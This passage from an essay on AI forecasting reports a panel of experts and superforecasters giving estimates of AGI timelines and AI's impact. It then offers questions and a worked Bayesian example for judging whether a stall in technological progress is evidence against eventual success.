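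The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been steadier. Its members are AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting events of all kinds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers their answers from April and May. They estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039, again assuming that it happens this century. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date is closer to 2057, though combining medians in this way is only approximate.

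Nine months earlier, the same panellists had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over those nine months, which included the gloom of late 2025 and the recovery of early 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel was too cautious on a narrower question. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

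In the spring of 2026, well-informed people looking at the same history disagreed by about twenty years. Part of the gap comes from definitions, and part from the panel answering before METR's estimate came out. The rest probably comes from what they chose to count. *AI 2027* extrapolates how much AI speeds up research, which has been growing quickly, while somebody who thinks about how long large technical projects usually take is closer to Davidson's calendar years.

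### Questions for a new stall

The next time progress on a goal appears to stop, a forecaster can use the following questions to decide how much weight to give the stall as evidence.

1. Who expected progress by now, and how confidently? A missed date counts against the people who named it and the reasons they gave. It says little about a goal that most people expected to take much longer.
2. Which inputs have reached the people doing the work, as opposed to just getting cheaper?
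3. Is anyone still measuring? Good measurements were missing for speech recognition after 2004 and for pretraining in 2024.
4. How many new trials will the next few years contain, compared with all the years so far? If the answer is "more than in the whole past", the age of the stall deserves little weight, provided the forecaster has checked how that unit of trial would have performed in earlier decades.
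5. Does a method that works already exist on a small scale, as it did for speech recognition in 2010 and for language models in late 2024?
6. How would the forecaster have heard about goals that stalled and stayed stalled?

A forecaster can write down the answers in advance for household robots, whose makers blame a lack of data. Suppose the companies spend ten years collecting vastly more recordings. Suppose also that, if a shortage of data was the trouble, there would then be only a 10 per cent chance that robots still couldn't clear a table. If they still can't, the data explanation falls from its starting probability of 20 per cent to 3. The missing-principle explanation barely changes, from 40 per cent to 41, and the compute explanation rises to 42, unless the robots' computers have also become much faster.
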